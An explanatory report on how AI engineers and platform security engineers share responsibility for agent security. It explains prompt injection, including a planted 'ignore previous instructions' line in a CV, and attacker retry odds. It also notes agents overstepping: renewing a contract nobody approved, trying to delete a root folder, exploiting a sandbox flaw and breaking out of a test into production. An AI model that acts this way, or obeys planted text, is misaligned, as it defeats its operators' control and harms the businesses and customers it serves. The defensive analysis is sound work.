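# AI Engineers, Platform Security Engineers and the Division of Responsibility for Agent Security

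## What an AI agent is, and who builds and secures it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a shell command or an email service. Max Corbridge, a security tester interviewed on SE Radio, says that a chatbot looks up flights from London to Zurich, while an agent books one, which means it has to log in somewhere and spend money.

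In most organisations, two groups share the work of putting an agent into service. AI engineers build the agent's behaviour by choosing the model, writing its instructions, connecting its tools and testing it. Platform security engineers govern the infrastructure the agent runs on, including identities, permissions, networks, isolation and logs. Many decisions that affect security do not clearly belong to either group.

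A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000 customer tickets a day and hands them to a refund agent, which reads each ticket, looks up the order record, issues a refund if the shop's policy allows one, and emails the customer.

### The parts of a deployed agent

The core of an AI agent is a model, which takes in text, outputs text and stops. It has no memory between calls and cannot run anything. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can only express the intent to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions and context, runs its tool calls and may apply permission rules.

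Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the ticket. The model returns a structured request to look up the order. The harness runs the look-up, adds the record to the text and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to refund £40, which the harness passes to the payment service, and the service moves the money. The harness calls the model once more to produce the email.

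The model decides to issue a refund, and the payment service carries it out. The request passes through several pieces of ordinary software on the way, and any of them can stop it. The harness can reject the tool call, the network can block the connection, and the payment service can decline the amount. None of these checks depends on why the model made the request.

The payment service needs proof that the request comes from the shop. A credential provides it, in the form of a password, key or token that a system accepts as a right of entry. But a credential can allow actions that nobody approved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop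 because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process the invoices, and pay. The vendor is approved and the amount is under the limit, so every component permits the payment, yet nobody authorised the company to enter a contract. Security engineers try to narrow this gap with least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs.

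The last part is the machine and network that all of this runs on. The machine can be a laptop, a server, or a container (a lightweight walled-off environment on a server). The machine and network determine which files the agent can open and which addresses it can contact. OpenAI warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned how much the arrangement of these parts matters when it built a hosted service for agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that its engineers first put everything into one container, so the code that Claude wrote ran next to the credentials. An attacker could then get the credentials by persuading Claude to read its own environment. The engineers moved the model and harness out of the container and left the container as a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses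 the agent can reach. They put the credentials for outside services in a separate vault. When Claude calls one of these services, a proxy fetches the right credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the sandbox ever holds it. The redesign also cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container before it could start. A safer layout is therefore not always slower, though Anthropic was also rebuilding the service to fix reliability problems.

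The vocabulary is not settled. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) uses "harness" for everything in an agent except the model, including sandboxes. The narrower sense, which excludes sandboxes, works better for questions of responsibility because the software that runs the tool calls and the machine it runs on often have different owners.

### Prompt injection, and the two kinds of control

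The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket in the same block of text, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, the best-known weakness of agents. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate may get the interview without having any access to the recruiter's system.

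SQL injection, a familiar problem in web development, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into, say, a search box, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine can never run the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they do not distinguish data from instructions internally. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a single sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark untrusted passages, or add a filter that looks for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filters are also limited because an attacker can reword or translate the same request endlessly.

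Corbridge says he never tested an AI system that he could not inject, but he runs a company that sells agent security, and much of his testing predates current agents. David C's argument is stronger because it rests on how models process text rather than on anyone's success rate, so it would hold even for a model that resisted 999 attacks in 1,000. He says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

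He advises assuming that the model can be fooled and limiting the consequences. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the refund agent as the shop planned it. Every ticket comes from a stranger, and a stranger cannot pay out money from the shop's account, so an agent that has just read a ticket should not be able to either. The shop would have to drop the idea or let something other than the model make the final decision on whether to pay.

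A model-level control is an instruction, training method or filter meant to make the agent choose correctly, and it works most of the time but not always. An enforced control is a limit set outside the model that holds whatever the model decides. For example, the instruction "Never refund more than £50" is a model-level control, while a payment service that rejects any refund above £50 is an enforced one. If the instruction held on 999 tickets out of 1,000, the refund agent would break it about once a day, and a dishonest customer who found wording that got around it could use that wording again.

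Enforced controls stop only what somebody thought to write down as a rule, as the invoice agent example shows. An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do after all enforced controls have acted. If the shop caps each refund at £50 and allows one per ticket, but sets no daily total, an agent handling 1,000 tickets a day could refund £50,000 a day. The refund agent could also leak customer data, because it reads order records and sends email. OpenAI warns that combining sensitive data with an outside channel can lead to disclosure even when each tool looks harmless alone.

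### The AI engineer

Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx, popularized the title "AI engineer" in June 2023 with Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer* (2023). A few months later, in *Open questions for AI engineering*, Willison (2023) credited him with introducing the term. Wang wrote that he was calling attention to a trend that had already begun. He argued that a handful of companies had hired most of the scarce research talent and were selling access to the results through APIs, so work that had taken a research team five years in 2013 now took some documentation and a spare afternoon. He estimated that there were about 5,000 researchers in large language models and some 50 million software engineers, and he expected a new occupation to emerge between the two groups.

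Wang called the working method "fire, ready, aim". An engineer builds a prototype by prompting a model, checks whether anyone wants it, and only then collects data to improve it. Wang estimated that this was 10 to 100 times faster than traditional machine learning. The essay mentions prompt injection once, in passing, as one of the criticisms of early products.

By 2026 employers had given the title "AI engineer" a fairly stable meaning. For *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026*, alexeyondata collected adverts from five cities in Europe and the United States and used a language model to sort 889 of them. About 70% were for people who build products directly on language models, another 28.5% were for work on the infrastructure around them, and fewer than 2% were for older kinds of machine learning. The article defines an AI engineer as someone who owns the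 design, evaluation and production operation of systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI sell access to. It lists evaluation and guardrails among the core duties, and security and compliance only as a secondary duty in some roles. The job may turn out to differ from the advert, but adverts are a reasonable guide to what a new hire expects to be judged on.

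That judgement is mostly about results for users. One employer advertising on SimplyHired wanted an AI engineer to improve quality, time saved and throughput, control cost and delay, and iterate quickly. The ad also included safety, as one item among several. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, names evals (tests that score an agent on a set of cases), A/B tests and monitoring as ways to measure results. For the refund agent, these would produce figures such as the share of tickets resolved correctly and the cost of each ticket. The daily work is largely repairs. Osmani describes it as finding each mistake the agent makes and engineering a change so that it never makes that mistake again.

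### The platform security engineer

The platform security engineer's job has older roots than the AI engineer's, and no single essay launched it. As companies moved their software to rented cloud servers, the DevOps movement brought developers and operations staff together, and many firms then set up platform teams to give developers ready-made infrastructure. Security became part of these teams' work. Gavant and Bangser (2023), writing for the platforms group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, announced plans for guidance on standard governance policies and on secrets management, the safekeeping of credentials.

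GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, describes its infrastructure security team in its public staff handbook. The page *Infrastructure Security* places the team in a Platform Security group. The team writes the security requirements for the company's cloud, reviews features that change containers, networks or secrets, manages access to the corporate cloud, and finds and fixes misconfigurations. Some of its work comes from other teams' requests for review, often after a feature has been designed. The team is now writing its requirements in a form that both engineers and AI agents can read, so that secure settings are included from the start.

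GitLab's *Infrastructure Security* job description calls for even intermediate applicants to have two years in site reliability (keeping large systems running), cloud security or systems engineering, plus a year of responding to incidents. Applicants should be able to think like both an attacker and a defender. People in such jobs succeed by fixing misconfigurations, closing risks and containing incidents. None of this improves when the refund agent resolves more tickets, which is one reason AI engineers and platform security engineers can disagree about the same agent.

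Some companies now hire for the overlap between the two roles. OpenAI's advert for a *Security Engineer, Agent Security* describes a job that covers identity, network and runtime defences for agents, and involves balancing security against performance and usability. The advert requires deep expertise in isolation techniques and lists familiarity with AI security as "nice-to-have but valuable". The AI engineer adverts are roughly the reverse, with cloud skills as standard and security as an extra. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that employers hire each group for one half of the problem and hope for some knowledge of the other.

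### Who else takes part

The same person can be both the AI engineer and the platform security engineer. In a firm with five engineers, whoever writes the refund agent's instructions may also control the cloud account. LangChain argues that even in larger firms, agent engineering is a set of duties spread over existing teams, with software engineers writing prompts and tools and platform engineers building the infrastructure.

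Large firms have the opposite difficulty, because more than two parties are involved. IT departments manage staff accounts and laptops. GitLab's infrastructure team leaves application reviews to a separate Application Security team, and according to GitLab's *Security Platform Stage*, a third group builds authentication, authorisation and secrets management for the company's product. An agent like the shop's would involve the responsibilities of all three GitLab groups.

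Open Security Architecture, a library of security design patterns, says that business owners, not developers, must decide what agents may do alone and what needs a person's approval, and that without such a decision agents end up with full autonomy. This seems right in the shop's case, because the head of customer service knows what it costs to grant or refuse a refund wrongly, and neither group of engineers does.

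### The decisions a deployment requires

Before the refund agent answers its first ticket, somebody has to settle the following, if only by leaving things as they are.

1. **Which limits to set, and where.** A refund cap can sit in the instructions, in the harness or at the payment service. The shop also has to decide which order records the agent can read and whom it can email.
2. **Whose credentials it uses.** The agent could borrow an employee's account or share the shop's general payment key. It could also have an agent identity, an account or credential that belongs to the agent and to no person.
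3. **Which actions need approval, and from whom.** A person who spent one minute on each of 1,000 refunds would need almost 17 hours a day, so the shop has to choose.
4. **What ships as the default configuration**, meaning the settings that apply when nobody changes them. The harness vendor chooses some of these and the shop's own engineers choose others.
5. **Who owns what.** Each decision needs an accountable owner, the one named person or team that answers for it, whoever carries it out. OpenAI advises companies to record an owner for every agent, pilots included, next to its purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take.
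6. **Who stops it.** Someone must have both the authority and the technical means to do so at three in the morning. These are two jobs as well: halting the agent may leave a token that still works, and revoking the token does not halt work already under way.

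## Why the two groups judge the same agent differently

Suppose the online shop's AI engineer has tested the refund agent on last month's tickets and wants to launch it on Monday. The platform security engineer wants two more weeks to narrow what the agent can do at the payment service. They may agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about launching on Monday, because they are responsible for different results, have different failures in mind and interpret the same test score differently. A breach or a delay would also affect them differently.

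### What each group answers for

Job adverts suggest that AI engineers answer mainly for results and platform security engineers mainly for incidents. Adverts can't show what choices people make once they have the job, and the best evidence for that comes from interviews. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All had built agents for end users and had tried to deal with the risks. Eight had the job title "AI engineer", most of the others were software developers or research scientists, and nobody had "security" in their title.

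Before the interview, each developer described the product, chose the three principles of responsible AI that worried them most from a list that included reliability, privacy and accountability, and rated how relevant the associated risks were. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random. In an interview of about an hour, the developer ranked the five and explained the order. Each developer also drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent them on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the right. For the refund agent, a wrong refund might be in the middle, with a misread ticket on the left and a daily cap on the right.

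The developers ranked a risk highly when it threatened the success of the product. Fourteen of the 35 considered whether the risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether it could bring legal or financial penalties. Nine considered whether the risk mattered to clients or to current business goals. One of these nine, who worked on a customer support agent, ranked leaks to outside tools first because clients always worry about them.

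Twenty-two of the 35 also said that engineering effort held them back, since every control adds complexity to a complicated system and needs upkeep as new attacks appear. Twelve said controls made the agent perform worse, ten said the work competed with business priorities, and nine said they were short of time. Lee and colleagues describe a trade between abstract benefits and tangible drawbacks.

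Fifteen participants described risks they saw as somebody else's, because another team had built the component or because the risk fell outside their job. An AI engineer whose agent answered questions about credit cards called himself "the tech guy" and left regulatory worries to the organisation. Six described misaligned priorities between teams. In the case Lee and colleagues recount, it was the product team that wanted better security. Its agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool did not prioritise fixing it, so the product team had to look for workarounds.

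These developers often reduced risk by making their agents less agentic, which helps explain the disagreement. Fifteen fixed some of the agent's steps or responses in advance, eight restricted its tools, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One IT team replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. The shop could do the same by having ordinary software look up the order and apply the refund policy while the model only writes the email. That would remove most of the danger, but also most of what makes the system an agent. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". An engineer responsible for the agent's usefulness will therefore tend, often correctly, to see a security control as making the product less useful.

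The study covers only IBM, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, and it relies on what people said about their own work. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on agent risks, so the sample probably overrepresents careful developers. Six participants mentioned misaligned priorities, but the counts only show who raised a topic, so the other 29 may have seen them too. The most important limit here is that Lee and colleagues interviewed only developers, and IBM's security staff might describe the same disputes differently.

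### Mistakes and attackers

Repairing the agent's mistakes works for the AI engineer because ordinary customers don't choose their words to cause trouble, so last month's tickets are a fair guide to next month's. Those tickets don't show how the agent would handle attacks, because customers wrote them for human staff and had no reason to hide instructions for a model in them. An agent could score perfectly on them without being tested for resistance to prompt injection.

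The platform security engineer assumes that an attacker will keep looking for a ticket that makes the agent fail.

Lee and colleagues list every developer's ranking, which allows a rough check on whether developers think less about attackers. Leaks of confidential data to users or outside tools appeared on 16 of the 35 lists, and 13 of those 16 developers ranked a leak first. Attacks also appeared on 16 lists. These included taking control of the agent, tampering with the databases and tools it relies on, and exploiting trust between its parts. Only three developers ranked an attack first, compared with about five expected by chance. So the developers cared a great deal about leaks, a security failure that clients ask about and that an agent can cause without an attacker. They did not give attacks the same priority, though 16 lists is a small number to draw conclusions from.

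Ignorance of attacks doesn't seem to explain the difference. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them complete security-relevant coding tasks with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, including those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. Bappy and colleagues attribute this to the tools, which present coding as getting something to work and leave security for the review afterwards. The study is small and concerns writing code rather than deploying agents, but it suggests that training AI engineers about attacks would not be enough to make them plan for attacks.

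The two groups' concerns also overlap. One of the IBM developers recalled that the cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, the top-level folder that holds everything else on a machine. The developer's account doesn't mention an attacker. Security engineers worry about accidents as well as attacks, and limiting which files an agent can delete helps prevent both. The groups disagree most about controls that would be unnecessary if every ticket were written in good faith.

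### Average behaviour and worst-case behaviour

Suppose the shop does test for prompt injection, and the refund agent follows 1% of the instructions that testers plant in tickets. The AI engineer can fairly report that the agent resists 99% of attacks, but the platform security engineer wants to know how likely an attacker is to succeed after repeated attempts.

If the model follows any one planted instruction with probability *p*, it resists all of *n* planted instructions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker who sends *n* tickets, each with a planted instruction, therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 tickets, the attacker's chance is about 63%. If better training cuts *p* to 0.1%, it falls to about 10%.

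| Chance that the model follows one planted instruction | After 10 tickets | After 100 tickets | After 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A tenfold improvement in the model helps, but an attacker can cancel it by sending ten times as many tickets. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Who's Going to Win the War?*, a post for the security company Pixee, gives a failing grade to a filter that blocks 99.99% of attacks, because an attacker can retry forever. The argument depends on those unlimited retries. An attacker would need about 10,000 tickets for a 63% chance of getting past such a filter, and this shop receives only 1,000 a day, so somebody should notice the extra tickets. Dabirsiaghi is right about systems that let strangers make cheap, unlimited and unnoticed attempts, but the filter deserves a much better grade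 once the shop limits how many tickets each customer can send.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but real attempts usually aren't. If the 1% arises because 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance. Once the second attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse it on every later ticket. An attacker who learns from the agent's replies could do better than the formula predicts. The 63% figure is therefore sensible for comparing agents, but a real attacker could do much better or much worse.

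The AI engineer's usual measurements will not reveal any of this. If one ticket in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and the agent follows 1% of them, it follows one in every 100,000 tickets, which would change the share of tickets resolved correctly by a thousandth of a percentage point. Yet at one planted ticket a day, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 100 days is again 63%.

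Which measure should decide the launch depends on what an attacker can gain from a single success. If the payment service caps each refund at £50 and allows one per ticket, 100 planted tickets bring the attacker one refund on average, and the shop loses about £50. The shop can accept that loss, so the average is the right measure. If following a single planted instruction could make the agent email out the customer records, one success is enough to do the damage, and the shop should care about the chance of any success. The two engineers could probably settle much of their argument by working out how much damage one success could do before they discuss percentages.

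### Who pays for a failure and who pays for a delay

When an agent causes a breach, the blame tends to fall on the security side. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security, by the security company Trellix. Most of them count AI agents as insiders, and 92% said their accountability for incidents involving insiders had grown this year. The survey also found that 69% worried about their own liability and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk. These are executives rather than the engineers who work for them, but an executive who fears personal liability is unlikely to encourage the team to take chances.

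A delay hurts different people. NetFoundry, which sells network security for AI systems, surveyed 200 senior technology and security leaders at large American companies for *Every CISO feels the pressure to secure AI. Almost none feel ready* (2026). The survey found that the average network change adds eight days between request and implementation, and 55% of respondents named dependencies between teams as a leading cause of such delays. The shop receives 8,000 tickets in eight days. If a person needs five minutes for each, the agent could have saved nearly 670 hours of work. The customer service department pays for those hours, and the AI engineer has to explain why the launch slipped.

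Delays can run much longer than eight days. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports that AvePoint, a data governance company, found that nearly nine in ten companies had postponed AI deployments over data security and governance concerns, by almost six months on average. A company may have good reasons to wait six months, so the average delay doesn't show that these companies were too cautious.

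A delay is also certain and easy to measure, whereas a breach that a control prevented leaves no trace. The security engineer can therefore rarely prove that the two-week delay was worthwhile, which gives an organisation a constant reason to put pressure on its security team. Delinea, an identity security company, reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 250 senior security professionals by the access management company Apono, in which most were slowing agent projects down. Both companies sell products that promise to ease the conflict, so they gain from making it look severe.

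### Surveys that do not fit the simple picture

Several surveys don't fit well with the account so far, in which builders trust the model and want to move fast, while security people trust only hard limits and want to wait.

Illumio, which sells software that contains breaches by restricting connections between systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. But when Illumio asked them to name their two main controls for AI, guardrails built into the model came near the top. An explicit definition of what the agent may do came last, and only about a quarter picked it. If security professionals reliably favoured enforced controls, far more of them should have picked that definition.

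The result is a little less strange than it seems. Containment from outside the AI and human oversight also came near the top, so respondents had not given up on limits outside the model. Each could name only two controls, so someone who picked containment and oversight might also have a permission list. IT managers answered as well as security staff, and the article does not separate their answers. But 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, a behaviour people usually attribute to AI engineers.

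Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, attributes the low ranking to friction. He says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations plan to lock the agent down once they understand it better, he says, "but that day rarely comes". His account closely resembles the IBM developers' complaints about engineering cost, and the same difficulty seems to lead both groups to take the same shortcut.

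NetFoundry's *2026 State of Secure AI Access* (2026) complicates this picture. In the survey, 60% of chief technology officers (CTOs, who usually oversee the people building a company's systems) were concerned about infrastructure vulnerabilities, compared with 41% of CISOs. However, only 10% of CISOs were very confident that their current security tools could protect AI deployments, compared with 18% of CTOs. In a sample of 200, that second gap could come down to about eight people, so it deserves little weight. The gap on infrastructure is larger. One explanation is that people worry most about whatever they handle, which would also fit the IBM developers' attention to risks close to their own product. Another is that platform engineers report to the CTO in many companies, so comparing CTOs with CISOs does not separate the two groups.

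Managers outside both groups want faster approval and better control. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Of these, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said the company's way of approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective.

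Together, these surveys suggest that incentives predict people's positions better than job titles do. Someone who has to get an agent working next week will be tempted to postpone the permission list, and that person may well work in the security department.

### The best case for moving quickly

The AI engineer's better argument is that people still want the work done when a control makes the approved agent slow or useless. If the refund agent never launches, customer service staff may paste tickets, including names and addresses, into a chatbot on their own phones. The shop then has no refund cap or logs, and does not know this is happening.

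There is some evidence that teams work around security controls they find slow or restrictive. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for *Reimagine 2026*. According to a summary in Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), some organisations still apply review processes designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking and do the work without the reviewers' knowledge. KPMG similarly says that many companies regard CISOs as blockers, so projects go ahead without them. In the Vanson Bourne survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading business and company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the security implications. "But what is the way forward, blocking access doesn't work",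 the manager wrote.

These accounts describe how refused or slow approval can lead people to use unapproved tools, but they don't measure how often it does. Nearly a third of the business decision-makers reported unapproved tools in use at their companies, but the survey does not show that slow approval was the cause, and people also use such tools because they are free or familiar. None of these sources compares companies with strict and loose controls to see which leak more. The accounts do establish that refusing an agent has a security cost, so the platform security engineer should weigh the agent's blast radius against what people would do without it.

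AWS still recommends limits on agents. It advises organisations to require human approval at first, give agents more freedom as they prove reliable, and set security limits outside the agent, because agents can misread or work around rules embedded in them.

### The best case for limits first

The platform security engineer's case begins with an attacker who can retry and learn. The controls that AI engineers most readily use strengthen that case. Seventeen of the 35 IBM developers worried that their own controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were AI models. One developer said that using a second model to check the first adds "another point of failure". *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related complaint that developers often leave security to ambiguous prompts or to end users who cannot judge the risk.

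Timing matters just as much, because a limit is least disruptive before launch, when nobody depends on the access it removes. Six months later, the customer service department may rely on an agent that can read every order record, and narrowing that access will disrupt the department's work. This is why Nandakumara's lock-down day rarely comes, and why a security engineer may be reasonable to insist on two weeks now instead of accepting a promise to restrict access later.

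Evidence from fast deployments gives this view some support. Among companies in the Vanson Bourne survey that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agent permissions. Help Net Security gives no comparable figures for companies that moved slowly, so speed may not be the cause. Severe incidents have also occurred. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

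Security engineers cannot reasonably stop at refusal. Dabirsiaghi, who sympathises with both camps, expects the teams that bring in revenue to win in the end, so he argues that security teams should build the fast route themselves by supplying AI engineers with ready-made sandboxes, restricted network access and narrow slices of data. He concedes that an AI engineer can connect an agent to a live system with a broad credential in a few minutes, while preparing a slice of data for one purpose takes proper engineering, and the slice may be out of date when the agent reads it. Pixee sells agents built along these lines, so he has an interest in the answer. But the proposal does address the reason that 22 of the IBM developers gave, since a control that another team has already built takes far less effort for the AI engineer to adopt.

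### How old the disagreement is

Most of this predates AI agents. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied how people deal with passwords at a time when many security departments regarded users as careless and unmotivated. They found that users did undermine password systems, sometimes knowingly, but often because of how the security department had implemented the system and because users lacked knowledge. They advised security departments to talk to users more and to design around the work users have to do. In the shop, that would mean asking what the refund agent has to do before deciding what to forbid.

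Later researchers moved the argument from users to developers. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of how developers cope with a Linux sandboxing tool, notes that many security interfaces are hard for developers to use, and that Green and Smith drew up principles for making cryptographic ones usable. The paper also discusses interviews with 13 expert Linux users, which suggested that people may abandon a program if its developers remove features to make it safer. Sandboxing sometimes forces developers to drop features such as plugins, so developers who sandbox their programs risk losing users to those who don't. The IBM developers who restricted their agents faced a similar choice, but the feature they had to limit was often the agent's freedom to act, which was the reason for building the agent.

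## Choosing between instructions to the model and limits outside it

Suppose the online shop has decided that its refund agent should never pay out more than £50 on one ticket. The AI engineer could add that rule to the agent's instructions this afternoon, the team behind the payment service could program it there next month, or the shop could enforce it at one of several places in between. In general, a control further from the model depends less on the model's judgement, but it is also less sensitive to what the customer wrote.

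### Instructions

The AI engineer writes the agent's instructions and can change them without asking anyone. Instructions take less work than any other control, and they can cover matters that nobody could put into code, such as how to answer a customer who mentions a death in the family. Adding a line removes almost none of the agent's capability. Upkeep is mostly retesting, because a new model may respond differently to the same sentence.

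Instructions to a model are vulnerable to prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". An agent instructed to show each user only the records that user may see will show more if someone's prompt overrides that instruction.

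### Input and output filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that scans text on its way into or out of the agent's model. AI engineers usually add it, either from the model's provider or as a product that plugs into the harness. An output filter might strip card numbers from the shop's emails, while an input filter looks for planted instructions. The input filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans whatever the tools return and adds a warning for the agent when a passage looks like an attempt to take it over, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

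The benefit of safeguards around the model varies a lot. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the agent's responses succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's added safeguards cut this to 2.09%. For an older model, Opus 4.6, working on a graphical desktop, it reports a 78.6% chance of a breach within 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards cut the risk by 70% in the first case and about a quarter in the second. The models and settings also differ, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap.

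In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler calls filters statistical measures and accepts them only as an extra layer. He points out that a model-based filter also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can aim instructions at the filter. Filters also raise false alarms. For example, a helpful customer message such as "ignore my last message, the kettle works after all" looks a lot like an attack.

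### Checks on each tool call

Ordinary software can inspect a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The AI engineer can build this check into the harness, or a platform team can run it at a gateway that all tool calls pass through. AWS sells such a gateway, which lets security, compliance and operations teams set rules without changing the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once a team attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

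AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example close to the shop's, written in Cedar, the language AWS uses for these rules. The rule is meant to let only a user named John issue refunds, and only of $500 or less. As printed, it permits only amounts below $500, so John could not refund exactly $500. The slip is trivial, but it shows that a control enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what the writer meant.

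A Cedar rule also cannot keep count, because Cedar looks at one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). This makes rules easier to audit, but a £50 cap will approve any number of £50 requests. AWS now offers rules that can limit how often an action runs or keep a running total, but its *Temporal policies* describes them as working on the history of a single session. If the shop's harness starts a new session for each ticket, the total resets each time and the shop still has no daily limit.

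How well a check works depends on the tool. A refund tool does one thing, so software can check the amount and the order number. A shell command can start a script that does something else, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that an application can no longer monitor what happens once another program takes control.

Brauchler recommends much the same rule as David C, that a model should lose its powerful tools once it has read untrusted text. In the shop, one model would read the ticket and could pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. A second component, which never reads the ticket, would decide on the refund. A dishonest customer could still lie about the reason but could no longer get an instruction to that component. The refund decision could also no longer take into account anything the customer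 explained in their own words. The AI engineer would have to build this split because it changes how the agent works.

### Limits in the affected system

OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For a refund cap, that means the payment service, where the cap applies to every refund request, including any from a thief who calls the service directly with the agent's key.

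The same principle applies to data. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves a record, so the model never receives anything the user could not open. The shop's look-up tool could take the customer's identity from the login used to submit the ticket and return only that customer's orders. A planted request for somebody else's address would then fail however the attacker phrased it. This works only if tickets come from logged-in accounts, since anybody can fake the sender of an email.

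Often neither the AI engineer nor the platform security engineer owns the affected system. The payment service may belong to a finance team or an outside company, and any change has to wait in the owner's queue. The cap also reduces what the agent can do, since a customer with a fair £80 claim has to wait for a person. And because it limits only the size of each refund, it doesn't stop the agent from making forty wrong refunds of £49.

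### Sandbox and network rules

Platform security engineers usually build the sandbox and the network rules. NVIDIA's guidance, which its red team wrote mainly for coding agents, requires that an agent connect only to known addresses, write no files outside its working folder, and never change its own configuration files, even if the user approves. The network rule stops the agent from sending stolen data to an attacker's server, and the file rules make it harder for a planted instruction to leave behind code that runs later. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also cover programs that the agent starts.

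NVIDIA lists the gaps that remain, including start-up scripts that run outside the sandbox, secrets left inside it, and flaws in the operating system's kernel (its core), which many sandboxes share with the host machine. A capable model can also find a gap without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an external tester saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

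The main drawback of a sandbox is the work of maintaining it. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Its documentation advises users to start with minimal permissions, study the blocked attempts to learn what the agent needs, and check that the settings do not stop legitimate work. Somebody has to repeat part of this whenever the AI engineer adds a tool. A full virtual machine also adds some delay, though NVIDIA considers it often modest compared with the time model calls take. A sandbox can also save time, because an agent that can do little damage needs to ask permission less often. This was part of Anthropic's case for the feature in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

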